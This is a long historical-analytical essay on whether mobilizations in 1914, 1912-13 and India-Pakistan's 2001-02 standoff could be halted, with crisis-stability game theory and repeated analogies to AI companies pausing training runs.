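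Belgrade had some merits as a threshold. It was a definite place, and everyone would see whether the Austrians went past it. It lay on the Danube directly across from Austro-Hungarian territory, so they could take it and claim a success without going deep into Serbia, and Serbia would survive.

But the Kaiser did not command the Austro-Hungarian army, which was supposed to stop. Bethmann Hollweg passed the proposal to Vienna late on 28 July and told his ambassador to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. He sent a much firmer telegram more than a day later. On 30 July Moltke pleaded with the Austrians to mobilize fully against Russia and assured them, in Oxford University Press's account, that "Germany is with you unconditionally." The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, is said to have asked who was in charge in Berlin.

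Berchtold did not want to stop at Belgrade in any case. He and his colleagues meant to end Serbia's power to threaten the monarchy, and they thought a brief occupation would leave the Serbian army intact and let Russia take credit for saving it. Austria-Hungary also could not invade for about two weeks. Its guns shelled Belgrade on 29 July, but its main attack was to come from Bosnia, far to the west, and it did not take the city until December. So the Kaiser was in effect asking Russia not to mobilize now in return for an Austrian halt in mid-August. An AI company that promises to stop at a capability it expects to reach next year likewise gives a rival little reason to postpone a training run today.

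According to *On This Day*, a chronology of the war, Russia offered at two in the morning on 30 July to stop mobilizing if Austria dropped the demands that infringed Serbia's sovereignty, but Germany did not forward the offer to Vienna. The offer did not depend on where the Austrian army stood. In a revised offer on 31 July, Russia did ask Austria to halt its troops on Serbian soil, but by then general mobilization had begun, and Russia promised in return only to keep waiting.

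Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement. He also doubts that soldiers simply overran a peace process that was about to succeed, because the military measures had frightened the politicians into negotiating. The partial mobilization, for example, changed Bethmann Hollweg's mind. A negotiated halt was probably possible on 30 July, but only if Vienna had wanted one.

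### Conrad's Second Army

Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had the flexible plan that Moltke and Yanushkevich lacked. He did not know in advance whether he would be fighting Serbia alone or Russia as well, so he divided the army into three groups. The largest would always go to Galicia to face Russia, and a small one would always guard the Balkan border. The third, about 12 divisions mostly from the Second Army, would help crush Serbia if Russia stayed out and go to Galicia if Russia came in.

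A swing force like this is useful only if someone decides in time where to send it. Conrad had repeatedly said that he must know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. Until then he could stop or reroute the trains without losing much time, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy. The first day of mobilization against Serbia was 28 July, so the fifth was 1 August.

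Russia announced a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone on the second day, early enough for Conrad to redirect the Second Army, but he kept it heading south. He had wanted a war with Serbia for years, and he seems to have hoped that Russia was still bluffing. News of the Russian general mobilization arrived on 31 July, the fourth day, and the Germans pressed him to turn his main strength against Russia. The two allies had never settled this properly. When Conrad had asked in May what Germany would do if it failed in the west while Russia attacked in the east, Moltke shrugged and said, "I shall do what I can."

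That evening Conrad asked Colonel Johann Straub, the head of his railway bureau, whether the Second Army could go to Galicia instead. Straub told him that turning the trains round would cause chaos. The lines to Galicia would be full for weeks with troops already assigned there, so the Second Army would arrive no later if it first completed its journey to the Serbian border. The alternative was to send the men back to their garrisons to wait, which would have looked absurd after crowds had cheered them off. Conrad accepted the advice.

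Conrad's own deadline for changing the deployment was still a day away when his railway staff turned him down. They had timetables for a war against Serbia and for a war against Russia, but apparently none for switching from one to the other once trains were moving. Either Conrad had misunderstood what his railways could do or his experts were too cautious, and like the Kaiser he had no quick way to find out which. But he had more power over the decision than the Kaiser did. Emperor Franz Joseph left the deployment to him, and he could have held the swing force back on 29 July at little risk, since Serbia was in no position to invade Austria-Hungary.

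The Second Army waited on the rivers Sava and Danube with orders to make shows of force but not to join in a full invasion, though some of it was drawn into the fighting. In the second half of August the Serbs threw back the main attack from Bosnia, just as most of the Second Army was leaving for Galicia. Its first units arrived at the end of the month, after the fighting there had begun, and others came later. Early in September the Russians took Lemberg, the capital of Galicia, and within days Conrad ordered a general retreat, with more than 300,000 of his men lost.

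The detour explains only part of this. Before the war, the Russian General Staff planned to field 728 battalions against Austria-Hungary and expected to face at most 673, so Conrad would probably have been outnumbered even with every unit in place. He fought the opening battles without most of the Second Army, which had well over a hundred battalions.

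## Mobilizations that stood down: 1912–13 and India and Pakistan in 2001–02

About a year and a half before the battles in Galicia, Austria-Hungary and Russia built up their forces along the same border and then agreed to send the extra men home. India and Pakistan stood down on a much larger scale in 2002, after keeping nearly a million soldiers mobilized between them for ten months. Neither case fits the popular picture of 1914, in which nobody could stop an army once it had mobilized.

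### The winter crisis of 1912–13

In the autumn of 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies defeated the Ottoman Empire, and on 17 November Serbian troops reached the Adriatic coast. Berchtold, already the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, was determined to deny Serbia a port there. On 21 November he asked Emperor Franz Joseph to mobilize three army corps in Galicia, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, a popular history series. Including the units near Serbia, the measures covered six corps.

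Russia already had more men under arms than usual. It had held a trial mobilization that autumn and then kept its oldest class of conscripts past their discharge date. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, puts the increase at 350,000 men. He estimates that by early 1913 Europe's armies together were nearly 750,000 men above their normal peacetime strength.

On 22 November 1912 the telegrams for a partial Russian mobilization were ready to go. The Tsar consulted his senior ministers before sending them, and he reluctantly let them talk him out of it. In July 1914 he stopped a mobilization again, but only for a day.

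In Vienna, the generals wanted to go further than the Emperor. On 7 December he agreed to raise two corps in Bosnia, Herzegovina and Dalmatia from 40,000 men to 100,000, but then refused to do more. *The First World War* distinguishes this increase from a true mobilization. On Christmas Eve the governor of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Oskar Potiorek, asked to call up reservists, with the support of the war minister and Conrad, who had just become chief of staff. Berchtold turned them down. Josef Redlich, a Viennese law professor, complained that the Emperor lacked even the courage "to have others lose their lives on his behalf."

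Berchtold thus held the generals back in 1912, though he refused to stop at Belgrade in 1914. Germany's attitude may explain much of the change. In July 1914 he had a German promise of unconditional support. The historian John Röhl told the Cambridge Blog that in 1912 Germany had decided to back Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia, until the threat of British intervention deterred it on 8 December. In his view, the loss of German support then held Austria-Hungary back. The head of the German foreign office also took credit for bringing Vienna to reason. But Berchtold was still resisting his generals more than two weeks after 8 December, so he probably had his own reasons too.

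The two sides still had to find a way to de-escalate. Prince Gottfried zu Hohenlohe-Schillingsfürst had spent five years in St. Petersburg and become a friend of the Tsar. Kronenbitter recounts in *Grenzen des Machbaren* ("Limits of the Feasible") that in early December Archduke Franz Ferdinand gave Hohenlohe instructions for a mission to intimidate Russia while Austria-Hungary prepared for war with Serbia. Two months later the archduke sent for him again, this time to prevent an escalation.

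On 4 February 1913, Hohenlohe gave the Tsar a letter from Franz Joseph. He told the Tsar and Sazonov that the Austro-Hungarian measures were defensive, which was not entirely true, and that his government might cancel some of them if Russia did the same. A press cable from Vienna, printed in New Zealand as *Russia and Austria*, described the letter as a request for "mutual disarmament."

Five weeks later, on 11 March, they agreed that Austria-Hungary would demobilize its forces in Galicia in exchange for Russia releasing the conscripts it had kept on, according to Mental Floss' *Austria-Hungary and Russia Stand Down*. Even so, the Russian communiqué caused a misunderstanding. That August, the Stratford Evening Post's *Austria and Russia* (1913) reported that the Austrian ambassador in St. Petersburg had resigned, and that a Viennese newspaper had hinted that the communiqué was partly to blame.

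The crisis is good evidence that Austria-Hungary and Russia could reverse a partial build-up. Germany did not mobilize that winter, so the crisis provides little evidence about whether Germany could have stopped a full mobilization.

The agreement did not slow the arms race either. The Balkan crisis ended Hungarian resistance to a bigger army and encouraged Germany to pass its army law of 1913. France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three. Russia drew up the rules for the "period preparatory to war" that it applied in July 1914. Stevenson argues that repeated alerts also accustomed leaders to the idea of fighting.

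### Operation Parakram

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in New Delhi. Twelve people died, including the attackers. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group operating from Pakistan, and demanded that Pakistan shut down both that group and Jaish-e-Mohammed, another militant group. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered the armed forces to mobilize, and Pakistan mobilized in response. *To the Brink* (Stolar 2008), a study based on interviews with senior Indian officials and officers, calls the standoff the largest military mobilization since the Second World War.

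The Indian operation, code-named Parakram, began on 19 December and sent about half a million troops to the border. An officer in Punjab told Stolar that they were "100% prepared" by 6 January, a little under three weeks later. Pakistan's army was about half the size of India's, and two of its corps were then on the Afghan border helping the United States hunt for al-Qaeda. Pakistan had to bring them back across the country.

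War first seemed close in the second week of January. The officer in Punjab said that his troops had orders to attack around the 11th. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, recalled that the cabinet's security committee had decided unanimously to cross the border and that "it would have been all out war." But American diplomats asked India to wait for a speech by Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf, after advising him in detail on what to say. India postponed the attack after Musharraf promised on television on 12 January that Pakistan would not let any organization use the cause of Kashmir, the territory both countries claim, as a cover for terrorism.

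By contrast, Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, told Stolar that there had not even been a risk of full-scale war. The head of India's foreign intelligence service thought a short, limited war was possible, and said he did not know whether any ministers were considering a bigger one. Stolar had no access to the cabinet's papers and treats his conclusions as tentative. Mishra may have wanted India's threat to sound real in retrospect, and Singh may have wanted the government to look restrained.

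The second moment came in May. On the 14th, three gunmen disguised as Indian soldiers attacked an army camp at Kaluchak in Jammu, and thirty people died, including soldiers' wives and children. Vajpayee told troops in Kashmir that the time had come for "a decisive battle." On 25 May Pakistan tested a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to most of India's large cities. Two days later, in another televised speech, Musharraf repeated his promise to stop the export of terrorism and vowed to fight if attacked.

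Mishra thought this speech had ended the crisis. The next day Singh called it "both disappointing and dangerous." Pakistan then blacked out parts of Kashmir for fear of air raids, and the United States urged its citizens to leave India. Mishra was astonished when Stolar told him about the blackouts years later. He believed India had already stepped back, but Pakistan could only go by Indian ministers' public statements and the guns still firing across the border. On 6 June Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf to pledge a permanent end to the infiltration of militants into Indian Kashmir, and flew on to New Delhi the next day.

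The armies stayed where they were all summer. The Week (2021) reports that India ordered its troops to pull back on 16 October 2002 and that they had returned to their peacetime bases by early 2003. According to India TV's *What was Op Parakram after the Parliament attack* (2025), India withdrew because it had largely achieved its aim of putting pressure on Pakistan. Outlook India's *Burden Of Peace* attributes the decision to the toll on men and equipment.

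The defence minister told parliament that 1,874 men had been killed or injured by the day of the pullback order, a heavy toll for an army that had not gone to war. Some had stepped on mines and others had killed themselves. Kanwal's *Lost Opportunities* cites a later ministerial figure of 798 army casualties up to July 2003, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier one unless it covers only deaths.

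Estimates of the financial cost also differ, mostly because they count different things. India's National Security Advisory Board reportedly put the daily cost at 70 million rupees, or about 21 billion over ten months. That probably left out the cost of moving the troops there and back. Army figures in the Business Standard came to 38.6 billion, not counting the withdrawal or the clearing of a million mines. The minister's total was 80 billion rupees, roughly $1.7 billion at the time.

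### Why these armies could stop

India's generals had chosen a date to attack, but their plan did not require them to keep to it. When Vajpayee let the date pass, the army could stay at the border and wait for new orders. Moltke's plan required an early attack on Liège, so the German army could not wait in the same way.

India did lose much of its military advantage by waiting. The army chief, General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, later said that his objectives were "more achievable in January, less achievable in February," and harder still in March, because Pakistan had strengthened its defenses. An officer in Rajasthan estimated that by June the army would have needed 10 to 20 more days of fighting to get the same result. An AI company that withholds a finished model likewise loses some of its lead while it waits.

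The slow build-up gave diplomats nearly three weeks to act, and those weeks probably mattered. But they cannot fully explain India's restraint, because the Indian army was ready several days before Musharraf's January speech and the government still waited to hear it. By May the troops had been at the border for months. India's defence secretary said in an interview published in early June that they could strike on three hours' notice, but they did not attack.

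Outside mediation has better support. Moeed Yusuf argues in *The 2001–2002 Military Standoff* that India pulled back at critical points because the United States acted as guarantor of Pakistan's promises and ensured that India would face worse consequences if it ignored calls for restraint. Consistent with this, Mishra said that the leaders were reluctant to fight and used "any opportunity available to us to postpone the action." The mediators succeeded partly because India's government was looking for a reason to wait. Bethmann Hollweg had no such partner in Vienna in July 1914. A mediator is not always necessary, since Austria-Hungary and Russia negotiated their troop reductions directly in 1913.

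Several scholars attribute India's restraint to nuclear weapons. Sumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty, whom Stolar quotes, argue that a Pakistani nuclear strike was Indian leaders' main concern. The danger was real. The general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning had told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use the weapons if India took a large part of its territory or destroyed a large part of its army or air force, and Indian officers described war aims that could have met both conditions. Yet the Indian ambassador in Washington said that his government was ready to act regardless, and Mishra said Musharraf's speeches were the reason for both postponements. Nuclear weapons may have had a more indirect effect, since Washington had strong reasons to intervene in a war that it feared would disrupt its campaign in Afghanistan and might well escalate.

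India could also check whether Pakistan was keeping its promise. Its soldiers on the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, could see whether fewer militants were crossing. That summer, its commander in the Kashmir valley told the American ambassador that there had been "a perceptible dip." Mishra said in June that India would wait and verify before taking further steps.

Finally, India had mobilized partly to extract concessions, so it could stop once it had some to show. The government's statement to parliament in November 2002, published by the Press Information Bureau as *Gains Accrued from Mobilization of Armed Forces*, listed Musharraf's two speeches, the banning of some militant groups, lower infiltration and a successful election in Jammu and Kashmir. It is doubtful that the mobilization caused all of this, but the list allowed the government to bring its troops home without admitting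 failure. Companies train models mainly to use and sell them, so a company that halts a run may find it harder to present the halt as a success.

### India's search for a faster army

Many Indian officers thought the operation had failed because it was too slow. The online encyclopedia entry *2001 2002 India Pakistan standoff* lists the three weeks of mobilization among the reasons for the failure. Experts cited by The Week doubted that the operation had achieved anything militarily, and the 2008 attack on Mumbai weakened the claim that the operation had made Pakistan more cautious.

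In 2004 the Indian army presented a new concept, later known as Cold Start. Smaller forces based near the border would attack within days of an order and seize limited territory, without giving Pakistan cause to use nuclear weapons. One purpose was to act before foreign governments could intervene, eliminating the weeks in which American diplomats had talked India out of war. An AI company that released models sooner after finishing them would similarly leave less time for anyone to object.

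Padmanabhan's remarks support part of the case for speed, since India's advantage was greatest at the start. But Vajpayee had an army ready to attack in January and chose to wait, so a faster army would not necessarily have gone to war. He would instead have faced the decision before Christmas, before Musharraf's speech and while public anger was at its height. Pakistan answered Cold Start with the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile it first tested in 2011.

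## Did the timetables cause the war? The historians' dispute

Vajpayee had an army ready to attack in January 2002 but let the planned date pass. Historians have argued for a century about whether the leaders of 1914 were as free to hold back.

David Lloyd George said in 1920 that "no one at the head of affairs quite meant war," and he wrote in his memoirs that the nations "slithered over the brink." This view suited him, because he had sat in the British cabinet that decided to go to war. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, objects that the idea of an inadvertent war makes every government equally guilty and distracts from the people who made the decisions.

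The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1963 that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables," a line that Herwig quotes in order to attack it. In Taylor's view, governments had counted on their war plans to deter one another. Once one of them mobilized anyway, the others had to follow or fall behind, and Germany's plan sent its army straight into Belgium. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), Taylor remarked that "the deterrent failed to deter" and that readers who liked a contemporary moral could find one there. He was writing when the United States and the Soviet Union relied on nuclear missiles to deter each other.

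Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* had already brought a similar account to a large readership. In it, the general staffs, tied to their schedules, press their governments for the order to move before the enemy can gain a few hours.

Neither Tuchman nor Taylor consistently supports the timetable thesis. Tuchman used Staabs's charts to argue that the German army could have turned east, which implies that the railways were more flexible than the planners. Taylor had earlier explained the war by what German leaders wanted. According to Mulligan's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016), Taylor argued in 1945 that the German elites saw war as a solution to their problems at home. In his later survey of European diplomacy, he blamed the incompetence of the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg and the ambitions of the generals.

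The thesis also treats three claims as one: that the plans were technically rigid, that the civilians did not understand them, and that their rigidity caused the war. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but it does not establish the other two.

### How rigid were the plans?

In 1914, redirecting an army was much harder than holding it back. The Tsar stopped a general mobilization with one telephone call, but nobody could have redirected the whole German deployment overnight.

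Much of the pressure on governments came from generals' estimates of what their countries would lose by waiting. Joffre warned the French cabinet on 31 July that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometers of territory for every 24 hours it delayed mobilizing. His ministers could weigh this against other considerations, and they had already accepted some military risk by holding their troops back from the border. Mulligan notes that in the last days of the crisis, governments gave up some of the advantages of a sudden strike to present themselves as the defenders.

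The political scientist Jack Levy takes a middle position. He asked whether the war resulted more from the leaders' interests and the constraints on them or from their mismanagement of the crisis, and concluded that they had "some room to maneuver, but not much," and less as the crisis went on. Military routines were one constraint, because a general staff that has prepared only one plan can offer its government little else. But Levy also includes the alliances, the balance of power and each state's domestic problems as constraints, and he thinks war was already likely when Princip shot the archduke. If he is right, a more flexible timetable would have helped but might not have prevented the war.

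Other political scientists have asked why the general staffs wrote such hurried plans. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blames a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire, quick-firing rifles and railways all favored the defender, as four recent wars had shown. European armies nevertheless adopted offensive doctrines between 1892 and 1913. Even in neutral Belgium, some officers wanted to attack so that nobody would ignore them.

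Some of the reasoning was poor. Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme commander of the Allied armies, imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000. If each man fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With weapons that fired ten times as fast, the difference would be 10,000, so Foch concluded that better firearms helped the attacker. But the attackers would still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, who could shoot from cover at men crossing open ground.

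Van Evera argues that the belief that attacking was easy made everyone hurry. If a small head start can win a great deal of territory, each side wants to mobilize first and to hide its plans and grievances from the other, which leaves diplomats with less time and less information. Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), looked for the source of the belief inside the armies. He argued that offensive plans gave the generals prestige, resources and independence from civilians, and that weak civilian control left their bias toward attacking unchecked.

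The AI equivalent would be a shared belief that whoever first builds a very capable model will gain a decisive advantage. Companies that believed this would rush even if it were false, and the people best placed to correct them might have professional reasons not to.

Keir Lieber disputes the history behind Van Evera's argument in *The New History of World War I* (2007), arguing that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. The historian Stig Förster had also found that they understood what a war would be like, though he was struck by how little they had prepared for one. This evidence weakens the claim that illusions about an easy victory caused the war. It weakens less the claim that the generals feared losing time, since a general who expects a hard war may be even more anxious for a good start.

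### What the civilians knew

Ministers who did not understand the plans might have ordered a mobilization as a diplomatic warning and started a war by accident. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor who wrote a three-volume history of the crisis, thought something like this had happened in Russia, and he criticized Sazonov for misunderstanding mobilization. But he assigned the "final, definite responsibility" to the German planners, whose mobilization made war certain.

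The German historian Gerhard Ritter, a veteran of the war, accused Bethmann Hollweg of accepting military necessity without question. He thought the Schlieffen Plan put technical considerations above what was politically possible, and that neither the soldiers nor the civilians in Berlin had wanted war.

Marc Trachtenberg rejects this picture of lost control. He argued in an article of 1990–91 and in his book *History and Strategy* (1991) that the statesmen knew what mobilization meant and chose it. On 29 July, for example, Bethmann Hollweg warned Sazonov that if Russia's measures continued, Germany would have to mobilize, and a European war could then hardly be avoided. Sazonov had received this warning when he went to see the Tsar the next afternoon.

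Trachtenberg also offers an explanation for why governments that understood the danger made so little effort to settle. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, he draws on Thomas Schelling and other Cold War theorists of bargaining, who held that states compromise only when war seems close. A government that hopes its opponent will give way first therefore has a reason to delay its own concessions. Germany's late interest in a settlement would fit this pattern and need not mean that Germany had already decided on war.

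Trachtenberg argues persuasively that the civilians understood what mobilization meant in general, but they knew much less about the details. The German General Staff had kept the attack on Liège secret even from the Kaiser, and the Russian ministers agreed to a partial mobilization before they understood its technical problems. Secrecy could also leave soldiers uninformed. Herwig recounts that the Italian chief of staff, Alberto Pollio, did not know his country's treaty obligations and in April 1914 was still offering Austria-Hungary troops for a war with Russia and Serbia.

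The civilians thus seem to have known they were risking war, but not how many days they had left to change their minds. An AI company's board could likewise understand what a threshold means without knowing which step in the next training run would be hard to reverse.

### Did the rigidity cause the war?

Herwig calls the timetable argument "specious" because it reverses cause and effect. In each capital, at most about a dozen people decided on war, and the generals' demands had no effect until the politicians agreed. Conrad had called for war for years, and his government had turned him down every time. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but its ministers regarded the attack on Serbia as a provocation and declared their country neutral.

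The earlier crises support Herwig. Levy similarly argues in *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a debate with Mulligan and colleagues, that a full explanation of the war must also explain why the same powers avoided one in previous crises, when many of the same conditions existed. They had railways and mobilization plans in 1912 as well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Germany still had its alternative eastern plan that winter. Its plans were more rigid by 1914, so rigidity may have contributed to the war.

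In the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer offered the most influential rival explanation. He argued that German leaders had planned a war of aggression from December 1912, because they feared for the stability of their regime and for Germany's position abroad. By the 1970s, Mulligan writes, this was the new orthodoxy.

Fischer's key evidence was a meeting the Kaiser held with his generals and admirals on 8 December 1912, where Moltke said "the sooner, the better." Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the navy office, asked for a delay of a year and a half, until the summer of 1914. John Röhl, who found the original diary entry of an admiral at the meeting and passed it to Fischer, still thinks the same leaders carried out a plan in 1914.

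Thomas Otte replies that Bethmann Hollweg was not at the meeting and mocked it. He adds that no systematic preparation for war followed, and that Germany did not coordinate its plans with Austria-Hungary. He believes the Germans miscalculated in 1914 because they had no plan at all. Röhl answers that ten days before the meeting, Bethmann Hollweg had told the leaders of the South German states that Germany must stand by Austria-Hungary in a war. This is good evidence that the chancellor would accept a war, but Otte's points, especially the lack of coordination with Vienna, make it doubtful that anyone had scheduled one.

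There is better evidence that German leaders thought in terms of preventive war, preferring to fight now rather than later on worse terms. Bethmann Hollweg admitted in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war." He said the military had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. Some historians, including Otte, deny that Bethmann Hollweg thought this way during the crisis, and he may have been trying to shift the blame to the generals.

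Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in France. General Edouard de Castelnau, the army's second-highest officer, wrote on 30 July that France "would never find a better occasion," though he privately thought it would be better, in technical military terms, to wait a year. In a diary note of 6 August, President Poincaré worried that Germany might let the United States mediate. He called mediation "the worst thing that could happen to us," since France would then face a Germany as powerful as ever.

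Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, who reply to Trachtenberg in the same forum, reject the parallel. Copeland argues that France and Russia would have preferred peace but correctly believed that Germany was determined to fight. Schuker says that preventive thinking in those two countries was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there. Poincaré's note counts somewhat against Schuker's claim, because Poincaré was a civilian and the president. But he wrote it after the war had begun, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in July.

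### The railway race

Railways do matter to this explanation, but mainly because of lines Russia had not yet built. Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable*, turned Taylor's phrase into a question and examined the competition in railway building before the war. As he explains in his later study of land armaments, Russia reorganized its army in 1910 to mobilize faster. In December 1913 it signed a railway agreement with France that would let it move its mobilized divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917–18.

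Each day that Russia saved would leave Germany one day less to defeat France. The Russian parliament gave final approval to a large expansion of the army on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination in Sarajevo. Levy puts the planned increase at 40 percent by 1917. A Belgian law of 1913 would also strengthen the garrison at Liège. Germany could not easily spend more in response. It was running a deficit, and it had paid for its last army law with a one-off wealth tax that passed only with Socialist votes.

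Stevenson concludes that the arms race was a necessary condition for the war but does not fully explain it. He finds a similar pattern in 1870, when the military chiefs of both France and Prussia thought the moment favorable for war. In his view, an arms race becomes dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other. But a Franco-German race in the late 1880s and early 1890s shared many of these features and ended in a fairly stable balance, so such races do not always lead to war.

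The railway race gave German leaders a reason not to stop, but it did not make stopping impossible. Historians still disagree about whether the leaders' fear of a rearmed Russia was justified. Schuker points out that they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, finds the fear reasonable.

Some Germans at the time thought waiting would help their country. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes predicted that Germany would be the economic master of Europe after three or four more years of peace. A week before the assassination, the banker Max Warburg told the Kaiser that "Germany becomes stronger with every year of peace." Both men were thinking of trade and industry, not the Russian divisions that the generals were counting.

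An AI company that refuses to stop because its rivals are catching up is making the same kind of forecast as Moltke. That forecast may depend on whether the company measures its position by test scores, revenue or access to chips.

### Where the dispute stands

Historians still disagree about who was responsible for the war. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014) write in *July 1914 revisited and revised* that the belief in full German responsibility is eroding because recent research finds more fault with Serbia, Russia and France. Mulligan observes that every consensus on the subject has been short-lived.

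Historians agree more about the timetables. Trachtenberg criticizes Fischer and Schuker defends him, yet both hold that governments made the decisions. Schuker wrote in TIME in 2014 that "disembodied forces do not cause war in the absence of human agency." Most specialists now seem to accept that the plans limited leaders' options in the last days of the crisis, but few would still agree with Taylor that the timetables imposed the war.

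The dispute affects how an AI company should prepare for a halt. If Taylor was right, the company mainly needs a program that is easier to stop, with a current plan for its chips and staff and no irreversible step just after a threshold. But if the leaders of 1914 could have stopped and chose not to, these precautions will help only someone who already wants to halt. The company's leaders would also need to believe they could stop without losing their positions, or someone with less to lose would have to make the decision.

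Levy's work suggests that the practical precautions still matter, because leaders may change their minds late. Bethmann Hollweg encouraged Austria-Hungary for more than three weeks before he tried to restrain it, and by then he had about two days left.

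## Crisis stability: when stopping is dangerous and when a promise to stop is believed

A leader who decides late that he wants to stop, as Bethmann Hollweg did, may find that stopping has become dangerous. If he halts and his rival does not, he could lose the war he was trying to avoid. Political scientists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side would gain by acting first, even if it feared that the other was about to act. Most of their theory dates from the Cold War, but it helps with AI because it distinguishes rivals who need only reassurance from those who would race anyway.

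### The fear of being second

The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the problem in a paper for RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he guesses what the burglar is thinking. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational people who fully understood this predicament could still end up shooting. He looked for a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of what the other fears makes an attack more likely.

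Warning systems have a related problem. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling points out that a radar crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and start a war. More money can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, a crew that guards more carefully against one will usually commit more of the other. A government that dreads being second will accept more false alarms, and so will an AI company that treats every rumor of a rival's secret training run as true.

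In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that by 1914 railways and trained reserves had made speed valuable and mobilization hard to interrupt, so governments could no longer easily prepare for war without bringing it closer. His general point holds despite historians' doubts about the timetables. The danger comes more from the advantage of acting quickly than from the size of the armies, and two large armies that would fight equally well today or next week can wait.

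He saw a similar danger in the bombers of his own time. They were easy targets on the ground, so a commander might send them up in a crisis, but they were safe only while their fuel lasted. Before it ran out, the commander had to order an attack or bring them home to refuel, which would leave them less ready than before the alarm. His opponent would know that standing down exposed him for some hours. A halted training run is safer in this respect, because the checkpoint does not deteriorate.

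### A model of the decision to move

Fear of being struck first can lead a government to attack even when it prefers peace. Suppose peace is worth 0 to the government. If it moves first it loses *a*, since even a successful attack uses up lives and money. If it is struck first it loses *b*, which is more. If it thinks its rival will move with probability *p*, its average loss from waiting is *p* × *b*. It does better to move when this is greater than *a*, that is, when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

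With *a* = 6 and *b* = 10, the trigger is 0.6, and the government waits unless it thinks an attack is clearly more likely than not. If the government becomes more vulnerable but no more aggressive, and *b* rises to 30, the trigger falls to 0.2. It would then move even if it thought the odds of peace were three to one.

Each side's fear increases the other's when neither knows how vulnerable the other is. Suppose each government is equally likely to be sheltered (*b* = 10) or exposed (*b* = 30) and knows only its own position. Suppose also that each sees a 15 percent chance that the other is bent on war regardless. That chance is below both triggers, so governments that want peace can wait.

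Then a hostile speech or a troop movement raises the suspected chance that a rival is aggressive from 15 percent to 25. An exposed government now moves, because its trigger is 20 percent. A 25 percent risk alone would not make a sheltered government move, but it also has to allow for a peaceful rival that moves out of fear. The chance that its rival is peaceful but exposed is half of the remaining 75 percent, or 37.5 percent. Together the risks total 62.5 percent, just above the sheltered government's trigger of 60 percent, so it moves too. A ten-point rise in suspicion has made war certain, even though both governments may have wanted peace.

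For a pause in AI development, "moving" means continuing to train, and "being struck" means having paused while a rival continued. A company with *a* = 6, perhaps reflecting the risk of an accident, and *b* = 30 would need to be at least 80 percent sure that its rivals had stopped before it stopped too. A company with a long lead has a smaller *b*, so it can stop on weaker assurances and is the natural one to stop first.

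### When reassurance is enough

In the stag hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he expects the others to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners held separately each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed.

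The model covers both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. When *a* is positive, the game is a stag hunt. Moving first is worse than peace, so a government moves only out of fear, and anything that convincingly lowers *p* will keep the peace. If the government would gain by moving first, *a* and the trigger are both negative, and it moves even when it is certain that its rival will not, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring it only confirms that its rival is off guard, so it will hold back only if someone changes the payoffs, for example with a penalty.

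Fear of decline can turn one game into the other. Suppose peace now means a loss of 3 for a government, because its rival is growing stronger. With *a* = 6 and *b* = 10, the trigger drops from 0.6 to about 0.43. If the loss is 7, the government moves even when it sees no risk of attack. Gavin quotes political scientists who have described Germany's railway advantage in 1914 as a "wasting asset." A promise that Russia would not attack that summer would have done little to satisfy Moltke.

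Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that states can more easily escape this trap when defense has the advantage over attack and when they can tell a neighbor's defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defense has the advantage, being struck first is less of a disaster, so every state can wait longer. If preparations are easy to tell apart, a state can protect itself without frightening others. Before 1914, European generals' belief in the offensive made defense seem weaker than it was.

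RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply these games to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models two countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. Each chooses between a baseline approach and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of hurrying, both have reason to hurry, and they can get stuck doing so even though both would gain by slowing down together. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

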